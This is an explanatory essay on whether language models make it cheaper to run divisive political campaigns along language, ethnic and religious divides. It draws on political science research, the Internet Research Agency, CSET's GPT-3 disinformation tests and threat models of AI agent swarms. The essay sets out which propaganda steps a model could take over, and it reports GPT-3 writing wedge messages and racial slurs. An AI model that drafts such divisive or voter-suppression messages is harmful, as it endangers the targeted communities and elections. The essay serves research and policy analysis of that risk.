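# AI-generated persuasion and the exploitation of language and identity divides

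## Identity divides, wedge issues and the politics of language

Language models learn from large amounts of text and write fluent prose on request. A user can ask one for a political message and then have it rewritten for farmers, pensioners or speakers of a minority language. Parties, movements and foreign governments tailored messages to particular groups long before the technology existed, sometimes to set those groups against each other. The question is whether language models make this work cheaper and more effective along the lines that divide a society, such as language, ethnicity, religion or region, and whether the difference is big enough to change elections or relations between the groups.

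Researchers have tested AI persuasion mostly on policy questions in the United States and Britain, and rarely on language or ethnic divides. Any judgment of its effect on those divides has to start from older political science research on why some divides decide elections and cause mass protests while others, between groups that differ just as much, hardly affect politics.

### Cleavages

Political scientists use the word cleavage for a lasting social division that people identify with and that parties or movements organise around. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan established the term in the field with their 1967 essay "Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments", which traced Western European parties to conflicts that arose from nation-building and industrialisation. These conflicts pitted the centre against outlying regions with their own speech and customs, the state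 against the church, landed interests against industry, and employers against workers. Parties formed along these lines, enrolled voters, and kept the divisions alive long after the original conflicts had faded.

In *Identity, Competition, and Electoral Availability* (1990), Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair made the definition of a cleavage stricter by requiring a social difference that exists apart from politics, a sense of belonging together among the people on one side, and an organisation that acts for them. Left-handed people differ from everybody else, but they have no party and little sense of common cause, so handedness is not a cleavage. Propaganda can influence some of these components but not others. It can't turn a Dutch speaker into a French speaker, but it may change how strongly she feels Flemish and whether she thinks that feeling should decide her vote.

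Where one cleavage shapes most political competition, as in Sri Lanka or Northern Ireland, political scientists speak of a divided society.

### How a wedge works

A wedge issue is one that a politician raises because it splits the opponent's supporters. The standard account is *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), by the political scientists Hillygus and Shields, which examines the use of abortion, gay marriage and immigration in US presidential campaigns. Wedge issues target cross-pressured voters, whose party pulls them one way while their view or identity on some issue pulls them the other. *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*, from the University of Arkansas, gives anti-abortion Democrats and environmentalist Republicans as examples. These voters follow politics and have firm opinions, but both parties can hope to win them because those opinions do not all match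 one party's positions.

A hypothetical election with 100 voters in two language groups, X and Y, shows how a wedge issue works. Party A wins 54 to 46, with 34 votes from group X and 20 from group Y. Before the next election, a dispute begins over which language state schools should teach in, and party B sides with group X. Five of A's voters in group X switch to B, and A loses 49 to 51.

Nobody in this story changed their mind about schools. The five defectors already wanted teaching in their own language when they voted for A, but they cared more about something else, such as taxes. The row raised the salience of the language divide, meaning how much it weighs when people judge and vote, as distinct from which side they take. One defector might rate A three points above B on taxes, and B two points above A on schools. If taxes carry 70 per cent of the weight in her decision and schools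 30 per cent, A leads by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 points. If the weights were swapped, B would lead by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. She switches to B once schools carry more than 60 per cent of the weight, even though her ratings stay the same. An experiment that measures persuasion only as a shift in opinion would miss this effect, because her opinion on school language is the same before and after the campaign.

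The example also shows how a wedge can fail. Each defector shifts the margin by two votes, because A loses one and B gains one. If the five had stayed at home instead, A would still have won, 49 to 46. B may also have Y voters of its own, who will dislike hearing their party campaign for the other group's schools. If two of them switch to A, A wins 51 to 49. B therefore has a motive to press the school issue where X voters will hear it and to talk about something else to Y voters. Writing different versions of a message for different groups is called tailoring, and it is the part of the job that AI might change, because AI can keep writing new versions at low cost. Hillygus and Shields had already linked wedge politics to technology, arguing that new information tools changed whom candidates talk to and what they talk about.

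It is less clear how often wedge issues win voters over. Campaigns also use them to hold on to their own conflicted supporters, and a reviewer at Good Authority asked whether defection or reinforcement is the larger effect, since a campaign can target its own supporters as easily as the other side's wavering voters. Multiparty systems further limit the use of wedge issues. In a 2014 study of European integration as a wedge issue in Western Europe, Marc van de Wardt, Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt argued that parties that regularly govern in coalitions hold back because the rival they split today may be a partner they need later, while parties that seldom govern have less to lose.

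### Why language makes a distinctive divide

A state can do without an official religion and leave the matter to its citizens. It cannot do the same with language, because teachers have to teach, judges have to hear cases and tax offices have to print forms in some language. Every choice, including leaving things as they are, suits some citizens better than others.

For most of history few people minded. Laitin (2000), in *Language Conflict and Violence*, gives the example of Philip V of Spain, who in 1716 required his subjects to submit legal papers to the royal court in Spanish. Catalan nationalists later treated the decree as the death of their nation. But Catalan petitioners had been hiring translators for decades, practically all such papers had come in Spanish since the 1680s, and hardly anyone complained at the time. Laitin follows the philosopher Ernest Gellner in explaining what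 changed. Once states ran mass schooling, and clerks replaced peasants as the backbone of the economy, the official language decided who could compete for good jobs. People whose mother tongue was something else now felt both shut out of the state and cheated in the labour market. (Every political message also has to be in some language, and listeners draw conclusions about the speaker from the choice, an effect that experimenters have tested in its own right.)

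Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, became independent in 1948 with English as the language of government. Many Tamils, a minority, had gone to missionary schools and held good government posts. In 1956 S.W.R.D. Bandaranaike's party won power after promising to make Sinhalese, the majority's language, official within 24 hours, and it passed the Sinhala-Only Act. Tamil politicians staged a sit-in outside parliament, bands of Sinhalese youths rampaged through Colombo, and more than 100 people died in the Eastern Province, where the two groups lived side by side. Bandaranaike then made a pact with the Tamil leader S.J.V. Chelvanayagam that allowed official use of Tamil. The main opposition party, which competed for the same Sinhalese voters, denounced the pact as a betrayal, and worse riots followed in 1958.

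Belgium has had a long quarrel of the same kind with hardly any bloodshed. Dutch speakers in the north and French speakers in the south have fought over schools, courts and the status of towns around Brussels. In 1968 a dispute over the French-speaking half of the university at Leuven, in the Dutch-speaking north, brought down the government. By 1978 the Christian Democrats, Liberals and Socialists had each split into a Dutch-speaking party and a French-speaking one. Belgium therefore no longer has a large party with voters in both groups, like party A in the invented election, that a politician could split over language.

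### The same two peoples on either side of a border

The Chewa and the Tumbuka live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company first drew the border for administrative purposes, without regard to the peoples it divided. *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (Posner, 2004) treats this division as a natural experiment, in which events sort people into groups roughly at random. The two peoples differ in language and custom as much in Zambia as in Malawi. If cultural difference by itself caused political hostility, relations between them should be similar in both countries.

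Posner found that Chewas and Tumbukas in Malawi were more likely to object to marriage with the other group, and less willing to vote for one of its members, than Chewas and Tumbukas in Zambia, where the two groups are political allies.

The cultural difference is the same in both countries, and he attributes the contrast to the size of the groups relative to each country. Malawi is small enough that each group can serve as a base for seeking national power, so politicians mobilise Chewas and Tumbukas separately. In much larger Zambia, neither group is large enough to help a national candidate much, so politicians appeal to both as people of the Eastern region, in competition with other regions.

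A natural experiment with two countries in it has an obvious weakness, which Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, puts as a question: what exactly is the treatment? Zambia and Malawi differ in many ways besides size. Posner presented evidence against two rival explanations, the electoral rules and the influence of missionaries, and Dunning finds the argument convincing on the whole. Still, the comparison Posner needs, a smaller Zambia with everything else unchanged, is one that nobody can run. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi for its first three decades, also promoted the Chewa language, and one border cannot cleanly separate the effect of a leader from the effect of numbers. (Posner's side can reply that favouring the Chewa was worth Banda's while only because there were so many of them.)

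If Posner is right, someone who set out to turn Zambian Tumbukas against Chewas would have plenty of material, but few local politicians would have a reason to pass it on. That person would also have to choose which identity to address, because Zambians have several nested identities and their rivals may classify them by one they seldom use themselves. A profile in MIT News says Zambians complained to Posner in 1993 that Bemba speakers were running the government for their own benefit. The people they meant described themselves to him by tribe, as Bisa, Lunda or Mambwe, and not by language.

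### Language grievances, protest and violence

Laitin found that differences in language did not predict rebellion by minorities against the state, nearly the opposite of what the case of Sri Lanka suggests about the danger of language disputes. He used the Minorities at Risk database, which covers 268 politically active minority groups in 148 countries, and measured rebellion on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (protracted civil war). Minorities whose language belonged to a different family from the majority's averaged 2.06, while those who shared the majority's language averaged 3.40. The gap was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for national income, economic growth and whether the group had a rural home region.

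He then compared religious grievances with language grievances, meaning a minority's demands that its language be made official or used in state schools. The figures below are his regression coefficients. Each is the change in the outcome associated with one more point of grievance, except in the bottom row, which gives the extra change when a group has both kinds.

| | Rebellion | Protest |
|---|---|---|
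| Language grievance | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.28 (significant) |
| Religious grievance | +0.42 (significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Both together | −0.20 (significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Language grievances were associated with demonstrations and religious grievances with war. Among groups with the strongest religious grievances, those that also had strong language grievances rebelled less (an average of 1.05) than those with no language grievance (2.58).

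Laitin offers two main reasons. First, the state can make believable promises about language, because no government can switch a country's schools and offices to a new language overnight, and a minority would have years to organise against the attempt. Second, a minority's leaders find it hard to keep their own people in line, since any family can quietly have its children learn the official language and collect the benefits. Language groups lack the hierarchies that churches and mosques use to punish defectors. India's constitution committed the federal government to promoting Hindi, but southern states resisted and the government kept putting off the changeover. English stayed in use, and more and more southerners learned Hindi anyway. The movement for a Telugu-speaking state led to one death, that of a man who fasted in protest in 1952. Two decades later, Telugu speakers in the same state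 quarrelled over reserved jobs, which by the separatists' count led to more than 250 deaths from police shootings.

The protest result looks solid, but the evidence that language grievances calm religious conflicts is weaker. Its coefficient is barely twice its standard error. Laitin also notes that large-scale war broke out in only 3 of the 22 cases with strong grievances of both kinds (14 per cent), compared with 24 per cent across the sample. But 22 groups drawn at random would include three wars or fewer nearly one time in five.

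Other scholars have attacked the measures. *Language and Conflict* (2011) calls the coding of language difference that Laitin built with James Fearon deeply flawed because it records the ancestry of languages but leaves out vocabulary, grammar, script and status. That objection weakens the finding about difference more than the findings about grievances, which do not use the coding. Oxford Research Group's *Language, Religion and Ethnic Civil Wars* (2016) reports evidence that conflict within states is more likely between groups divided by language than between groups divided by religion. This is compatible with the findings about grievances, since language may separate the sides in a war over land or power while complaints about the official language still go mostly to parliament and the courts.

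Sri Lanka is the hardest case for Laitin, as he acknowledges. The anthropologist Stanley Tambiah saw the language law as one layer of a mistrust that also came from job scarcity, Buddhist nationalism and the resettlement of Sinhalese peasants in the Eastern Province. Laitin argues that the language dispute did more to restrain the conflict than to feed it. Civil servants of both groups went on working in English whatever the law required, and the deadliest riots, in 1981 and 1983, came after the 1978 constitution had given Tamil nearly equal status. But he concedes that the law was a public humiliation and helped give rise to the separatist movement, and that language quotas at the universities pushed young Tamils towards the guerrillas.

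Laitin's strongest evidence is that the Sinhalese, whom the law favoured, started most of the violence in Colombo in 1956 and 1958, so Tamil grievances cannot have caused it. This is a fair point, but his statistics leave out that kind of violence, because an index of minority rebellion against the state does not count a majority mob's attacks on a minority's shops. For anyone worried about divisive messages, such a mob is at least as relevant as a guerrilla army. A campaign that told a majority it was under siege in its own country, as politicised monks told the Sinhalese in the 1950s, could do a great deal of harm without affecting Laitin's figures.

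### Ties that cut across the divide

Mali has many ethnic groups, yet its parties do not form along ethnic lines and ethnicity is a poor predictor of how people vote. One explanation is cousinage, or joking cousinship, a set of alliances that Malian families made centuries ago on the basis of surnames and that people still honour. Someone named Keita can tease a stranger named Coulibaly with a standard set of jokes, even if they belong to different ethnic groups. Because these ties exist both within and between ethnic groups, they cut across ethnic divisions.

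Dunning and Lauren Harrison designed an experiment to see whether joking cousinage affects politics. They filmed two actors giving the same campaign speech in Bambara, the common language of the capital, Bamako, and showed it on portable screens to people they approached outside their homes across the city. They varied only the surname they gave the politician. A Malian surname reveals both ethnicity and cousinage, so the researchers used a table of more than 200 surnames to assign each viewer at random to a politician of the same or another ethnic group who was or was not a joking cousin. Other viewers got a politician with their own surname or were given no name. Afterwards the viewers rated the speech and the politician's competence and likeability, and said whether they wanted to vote for him.

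In the working paper *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting*, Dunning and Harrison (2009) report that shared ethnicity and cousinage each made a politician's promises more credible, but that neither came to dominate vote choice because the two ties cut across each other. In the published article, *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, Dunning and Harrison (2010) conclude that cousinage helps explain why ethnicity plays such a small part in Malian elections.

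The experiment is also relevant to invented speakers, because whoever creates one can choose the surname. In early trials, viewers given only a politician's surname identified the politician's ethnic group correctly 75 per cent of the time, from more than 14 options. The surname placed the speaker on one side of a divide, and this changed how people heard an identical speech.

Dunning and Harrison tested one ordinary speech, which did not try to stir up hostility, on residents of the capital, and women were underrepresented in their sample. Joking cousinage may not hold up under worse pressure. In northern Mali, the Tuareg and the Songhay are also joking cousins, as Bridges from Bamako's *What's to love about Mali* (2013) points out, but they have fought each other. One Malian told the blog's author that their cousinage was "non-binding".

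## The view that language models make divisive tailoring cheap

Dunning and Harrison changed how Malians responded to a speech by changing the speaker's surname. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg that the Russian government funded, went further by inventing speakers. Around the 2016 US presidential election, its staff posted on social media as Americans of different races, religions and politics, each writing for the group they pretended to belong to.

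People who think language models make divisive tailoring cheap often start with the IRA, because it shows how much labour the job took when people did the writing. They argue that propagandists had plenty of divisions to exploit but lacked employees who could write convincingly as members of communities they didn't belong to, and that a language model can supply that writing in almost any quantity.

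### What the Internet Research Agency did by hand

The IRA campaign relied on hundreds of people, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. IRA employees posed as Black activists and as conservatives, and directly messaged members of both groups. In 2016 they used Facebook to organise both protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes small slips that expose false accounts, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where an American would type an apostrophe.

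Twitter later gave researchers 8.8 million tweets from the 3,479 IRA accounts it had suspended. Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022), in *Black trolls matter*, used them to find which personas drew the most response. They excluded retweets and accounts they could not classify, which left 5.2 million tweets. Earlier researchers had grouped the accounts posing as Black activists with the American left. Three coders reviewed the 218 accounts in that group and moved 107 into a separate category for accounts posing as Black activists.

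Roughly 400 accounts posed as conservatives and collected 25.0 million likes, retweets and replies. The 107 Black personas collected 22.7 million from little more than a third as many tweets, so they averaged more than twice as many per tweet. The other 111 left-wing personas collected 4.6 million. Three-quarters of the tweets by Black personas received at least one like, compared with about 15 per cent of all the IRA's tweets.

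The IRA did not produce these numbers by retweeting and replying to itself, since its own accounts supplied less than 3 per cent of the retweets and about 1 per cent of the replies. But Freelon and colleagues could not see who was behind the rest, so the figures do not show that Black Americans were easier to reach than others. The best clue to who they were is an earlier paper by Freelon and Lokot, *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* (2020), which found that most people who replied to IRA accounts shared the politics those accounts pretended to have. Engagement also does not show that anyone was persuaded, and researchers who looked for an effect on opinions or turnout could not detect one.

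Even so, the study contains two hints that labour was holding the IRA back. First, the IRA put most of its English-language political effort into conservative personas, which earned less response per tweet than its Black personas. Freelon and colleagues cannot tell whether its managers noticed, but acting on the difference would have meant finding more people able to pass as Black Americans. Second, 59 per cent of the tweets were not in English, and Russian was by far the most common other language. That fits the idea that staff wrote mostly in the language they knew best, although it may only mean that Russians were the main audience.

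### Which steps a model could take over

Someone copying the IRA has to choose a divide, learn what each group resents and how it talks, write and translate the messages, keep up the personas, post, and answer replies. Goldstein and colleagues, a team from Georgetown, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined much of this work after a 2021 workshop with 30 specialists. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) did the same for African politics in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, with more attention to what people would still have to do. Together, the two teams divide the work between models and people roughly as follows.

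| Step | What a model would do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the divide | Summarise events, map online communities | Decide which division to work on, and why |
| Learn grievances and idiom | Supply tone, slang and references from its training text | Correct it with local knowledge |
| Write | Draft every version | Select and edit |
| Translate | Produce the other languages | Check them, above all in smaller languages |
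| Maintain personas | Keep each invented speaker's biography and style consistent | Lend real accounts and reputations |
| Post | Vary timing and wording so that accounts look unrelated | Obtain the accounts |
| Answer replies | Converse in real time | Supervise |

Writing is where the case is most convincing, because the number of versions multiplies so quickly. Party B in the invented election had two language groups to address and could have managed with two writers. If it also wanted separate versions for five regions and three age groups, it would need 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and four religious communities would bring the total to 120. Goldstein and colleagues point out that websites can already send different visitors to different articles, but that no human staff could write an original article for every combination of traits. A model could. Whether the extra versions are worth having depends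 on how much more persuasive a tailored article is than a general one, which they leave open. (How much money the method saves is also a separate question, and depends on people reviewing drafts faster than they could write them.)

A shortage of writers also leads propagandists into risky shortcuts. Russian military intelligence ran a false news site about Syria with invented journalists, and began copying text from one journalist's articles into another's. An editor at a publication that had received one of the articles asked about the copying and began to investigate after getting an odd answer. The IRA then tried hiring real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and some of them looked into their employer and exposed it. Automated accounts also risk detection because they often post the same sentences and platforms search for duplicates. Goldstein and colleagues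 expect models to remove the need for such shortcuts, since a model can write a new article or comment every time.

People who hold this view also expect more kinds of groups to run influence campaigns. If a campaign no longer needs a large staff of writers, smaller groups can afford one, and so can firms that sell influence to clients. A provider that screens its customers will probably accept a marketing company, since such a company has many legitimate uses for a language model.

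### The GPT-3 tests of 2021

The first major test of this view was CSET's report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, then the most striking text generator, the year before and still restricted access to it. The CSET researchers had access for six months and tested the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | Result |
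|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a medium-length story with a given worldview | Did well, and more consistently after extra training on examples |
| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Did reasonably well in a small test |
| Seeding | Invent narratives for a conspiracy theory | Easily copied the style of the US conspiracy theory QAnon; effect on believers unknown |
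| Wedging | Address members of a group, often defined by race or religion, to prompt an action or widen a division | With a person's help, produced credible targeted messages in minutes |
| Persuasion | Change readers' views on an issue | With a person's help, shifted survey answers on two foreign policy questions |

Wedging is the task closest to identity divides. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a person had to choose the group and the aim, then revise the prompt until the output was usable. One aim was to talk Christians out of voting, as Threatpost reported from a conference talk by the CSET researcher Andrew Lohn. In what CSET called a human-machine team, the model drafts and a person prompts, selects and edits. CSET found that the team needed only minutes to produce usable text.

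"Credible" here means only that Georgetown students found the generated texts believable. The researchers posted nothing live, for ethical reasons. The standard could also be generous. In the rewriting task, for instance, 11 of 20 slanted versions of a news agency article were each taken for authentic by at least one student. The tests show that GPT-3 could quickly write messages that looked authentic, but not that a wedge message would have kept anybody from voting or made two groups like each other less.

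In CSET's 2021 study, GPT-3 also used stereotypes and racist language when it wrote wedge messages, which CSET singled out as a particular concern. Lohn's interviewer, writing about the study for CSET, noted that the model used racial slurs and quoted the report's observation that extreme headlines controlled its output better than neutral ones did. Stereotypes suit messages meant to turn outsiders against a group, but they would probably expose an operator posing as a member of that group.

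Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported on a survey of about 1,700 people about whether the United States should withdraw its troops from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China. The share opposing the sanctions doubled after participants read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. Neither question divides Americans by language, race or religion, so the result supports the claim that generated text can change opinions but doesn't show whether it can exploit identity divides.

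"No currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA," CSET researchers wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). They imagined senior managers instructing a machine instead of overseeing teams of writers, then picking the best of its output. Accounts also remained a bottleneck. In their conference slides, *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser (2021) calculated that an operator would need about 350,000 accounts, each posting 24 tweets a day, to write 1 per cent of Twitter's 850 million daily tweets.

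These results come from GPT-3, a 2020 model that lost coherence in long articles and had no information about the pandemic. Neither failing should be attributed to the models of 2026, which write long documents and follow detailed instructions. Even then, CSET called its results a low-end estimate because a propagandist with more money and fewer scruples would get more out of the same system. Later progress has strengthened CSET's finding about drafting short divisive messages.

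The CSET tests did not compare GPT-3's writing with that of actual propagandists. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda*. They took articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns, had GPT-3 write its own, and tested both on American readers. The generated articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals. The team explain in a policy brief, Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda*, that earlier studies had tested whether readers found generated news credible or could tell when it was false, but none had used a real campaign as the benchmark.

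"Nearly as persuaded" is enough to support the claim about cost. A manager who can get almost the same result without the writers has a reason to do without them, even if the machine never beats a good propagandist. But the experiment compared human-written articles with machine-written ones, not tailored versions with general ones. It supports replacing human writing with machine writing, but provides little evidence on whether 120 versions would persuade better than one.

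### From drafting messages to running the accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, extend the argument from writing to most of the other steps. On Twitter, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the IRA's content. They attribute the IRA's small reach partly to the "cost, cadence, and iteration limits" of an operation run by people, and expect AI agents, models that can plan and act over many steps, to lift those limits.

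They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms. An ordinary network of automated accounts repeats a slogan on schedule, whereas a swarm could first map who talks to whom and which communities look receptive. Its agents would then join those communities, pick up the local slang, and stay for months. They could test millions of small variations in wording and share the successful ones with each other. With this kind of testing, the IRA would have learned, without hiring anyone, to write more as Black activists and post fewer tweets as conservatives.

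Schroeder and colleagues claim that agents could fit misleading information to each community's linguistic, cultural and emotional markers. Groups would then follow separate versions of events and find it harder to agree with one another. The paper does not test this claim, and it presents the harms as dependent on how platforms behave. In the invented election, such agents could pose as ordinary neighbours and keep bringing up school language to make it a more prominent issue. Schroeder and colleagues also describe the reverse use, in which agents planted in every camp create a false impression that the camps agree. A swarm's operator would choose between these uses.

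The 2026 paper on Africa sorts AI-assisted campaigns into four levels. At the first, people use models to write, translate and vary messages. At the second, people direct many accounts that each keep a distinct invented identity. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The paper calls the fourth level speculative and states that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, writes at one point as if swarms were already in use, but later concedes that fully autonomous swarms remain unevenly documented. The evidence better supports the more cautious reading.

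Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come soonest. Models would produce large numbers of messages, translate them and draft personas, while local people would supply judgment, accounts and names that others trust. An influencer or a diaspora commentator could pick a generated message, adjust it and post it as their own, so that a centrally run campaign would look like many citizens speaking up. Some evidence supports the simpler parts of this prediction. In one state-backed campaign they cite, operators published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

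Proponents of this view also examine how a persona signals group membership. Names, profile pictures, accents, religious symbols and remembered political events can all place an invented speaker on one side of a divide. Where people trust members of their own group more than they trust institutions, a speaker who seems to belong to that group may be more persuasive. A model can produce these cues in large numbers, but it can also get them wrong, and a mistaken regional reference can reveal that the speaker is fake.

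Of the steps a model can take over, answering replies may change the character of a quarrel most. Benabid cites studies in which models given a political persona held more firmly to their side when challenged and produced more extreme content. That would suit an operator who wants to keep two communities arguing. A model can also reply all night, whereas an employee has to sleep and may lose interest.

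### What the view predicts

If this view is right, we should see influence operations employing fewer writers for the same output, and groups that were too small to run campaigns in 2016 now running them. Each operation should also address more audiences. The Internet Research Agency had a few main kinds of American persona. Its successors should have personas for regions, denominations and minorities that were never worth paying a writer to address, and should drop unsuccessful personas within days. Copied text and foreign-sounding grammar should become rarer, which would make operations harder to find and these predictions harder to check.

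The boldest prediction is that language models will extend divisive tailoring to smaller languages. An office in St Petersburg could not easily have hired people to write as Tumbuka speakers or as members of a minority with a few hundred thousand readers, but Benabid argues that a few instructions are now enough to adapt one narrative to many languages and registers. Schroeder and colleagues, in a 2026 paper, accept this only in part. Models perform worse in African languages than in English, and a grammatical sentence can still be politically tone-deaf, so they expect operators to rely on local helpers or switch to a regional or colonial language. But they warn against treating a smaller language as protection, because the shortage of text that limits the models also weakens the tools platforms use to detect hate speech and coordinated accounts.

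## The view that writing was never the hard part

Sceptics think the hard part of propaganda was always getting people to read it, and that language models do little to help with that. They accept that a model can write versions of a divisive message for any number of audiences, but doubt that many people will see them, trust whoever posted them, or vote differently afterwards.

### Supply, demand and attention

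Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that cheaper production raises consumption only if people want more of a product than they can find. False and inflammatory political material was already plentiful. It is free to read, anyone can make it, and most of it goes unnoticed. The few people who read a lot of it seek it out, and they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. They care more about the overall story than the details. On this account, someone who wants to hear that the other language group is ruining the schools doesn't need a version written for her region and age.

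In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and judged that half had no deceptive purpose. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar with a video editor or a voice actor, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars. But these were mostly single fabrications, so the estimates do not cover the cost of keeping up conversations through hundreds of personas for months.

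*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes the argument at much greater length and treats attention as the main bottleneck. Voters in a campaign already receive more messages than they can read, so each new one has to displace something else. In Poland's 2025 presidential election, the candidate who posted most across four platforms got relatively little response per post, according to *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), Democracy Reporting International's review of online campaigning in the European Union. His far-right rivals got more, largely by attacking opponents and foreigners. Divisive posts apparently helped where posting more did not, and a model can write those too.

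Trust is also scarce. Simon and Altay argue that a shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people rely on the BBC to have checked it. A model can improve the video but can do little for the reputation of whoever posts it. This argument looks weaker where identity is involved, since a surname alone could make a politician more credible in Mali, and a model can invent any number of surnames. But the viewers in Mali had a researcher at the door holding up a screen, while an invented speaker online would first have to get people's attention.

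Platforms also charge to deliver advertisements, whoever wrote them, and some audiences cost more to reach than others. Campaigns could already target narrow groups before language models arrived, but mostly they didn't. Simon and Altay cite research finding that political advertisers spend most of their targeted advertising budget on ads that use a single criterion, such as gender. An exception relevant to wedge issues is that official campaigns in the 2020 US election used the finest targeting on Facebook mainly for highly negative messages.

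Finally, Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion rarely works, even with money and professional staff. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a separate experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change minds, but note that participants in the studies showing this were paid.

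People who hold this view cite elections in 2024. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. "We didn't need AI for misinformation in the Indian elections," said the media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur, who thought politicians already supplied plenty of it. Meta reported that less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers found on its platforms during that year's elections was AI-generated. These counts are more likely to leave out AI-written text than fake pictures or voices, because a paragraph drafted by a model and edited by a person looks like any other. Fact-checkers also look for false claims, so they can miss divisive messages that are true. Simon and Altay themselves give the example of a far-right politician who publicises real crimes by individual immigrants.

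### Who saw the Russian posts

The best evidence on reach concerns the Internet Research Agency (IRA). *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched the agency's posts with the opinions and votes of people who could have seen them. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts sent or retweeted over eight months by the accounts these users followed, and identified the Russian ones using Twitter's published list.

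About 63 per cent of the sample had at least one IRA post in their feeds, which scales up to some 32 million Americans. But 1 per cent of users, only some 15 people in this sample, received 70 per cent of the Russian posts, and 10 per cent received 98 per cent. From the study's totals, those 15 averaged roughly 31,000 Russian posts each over eight months, while the bottom nine-tenths averaged about ten. Most of the posts arrived because an ordinary account had retweeted them. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

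Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Because 15 people received so many of the posts, a few heavy users could distort this average, but the pattern held in a regression that gave extreme values less weight. The IRA's posts therefore mostly reached people who already supported its preferred candidate. Its Black personas drew more responses per tweet, but its conservative personas posted far more.

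Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign on eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims travelling to the United States, which both come close to identity divides. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the two candidates as further apart.

For all but one of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. That limit is loose, since a field experiment they cite found that targeted issue advertisements shifted opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations. The Russian posts could have had several times the effect of those advertisements without the study detecting it.

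The voting estimate is more precise, at 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. The top of that range is almost exactly his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If they turned out like everyone else, a shift of that size among them would have moved the national margin by about a third of a point, even if each switch moved the margin by two votes. Votes are also a better test of wedge issues than opinions are, because they can reflect a change in how much an issue matters to people.

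The study covered only Twitter, and the researchers knew which posts appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. Exposure was not random, so people who received many of the posts may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect. Most importantly, the estimates depend on the heavy recipients, who were mostly strong Republicans, so the study cannot show what would have happened if the same posts had reached cross-pressured Democrats. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have done most of its damage by convincing Americans that it had worked.

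In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who were on Twitter at least three times a week, in October and November 2017. Between the surveys, 44 people interacted with an IRA account for the first time, for example by liking or following it. The researchers compared them with 1,106 people who never had and found no effect on six measures, including feelings towards the other party, unhappiness at the idea of a relative marrying one of its members, and the range of political accounts people followed.

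A comparison between groups of 44 and 1,106 can reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Bail and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis over about two years, with 213 people who had interacted with IRA accounts, and again found no effect, but their only outcome measure for that period was how liberal or conservative people called themselves. The main surveys also came a year after the election, when Twitter had already suspended many of the accounts. The study could not measure votes and included no independents, and Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine whether the accounts had changed the salience of any issue. The study's most useful finding for the sceptics may be that interactions with IRA accounts made up 0.1 per cent of the likes, mentions and retweets of the people who had them.

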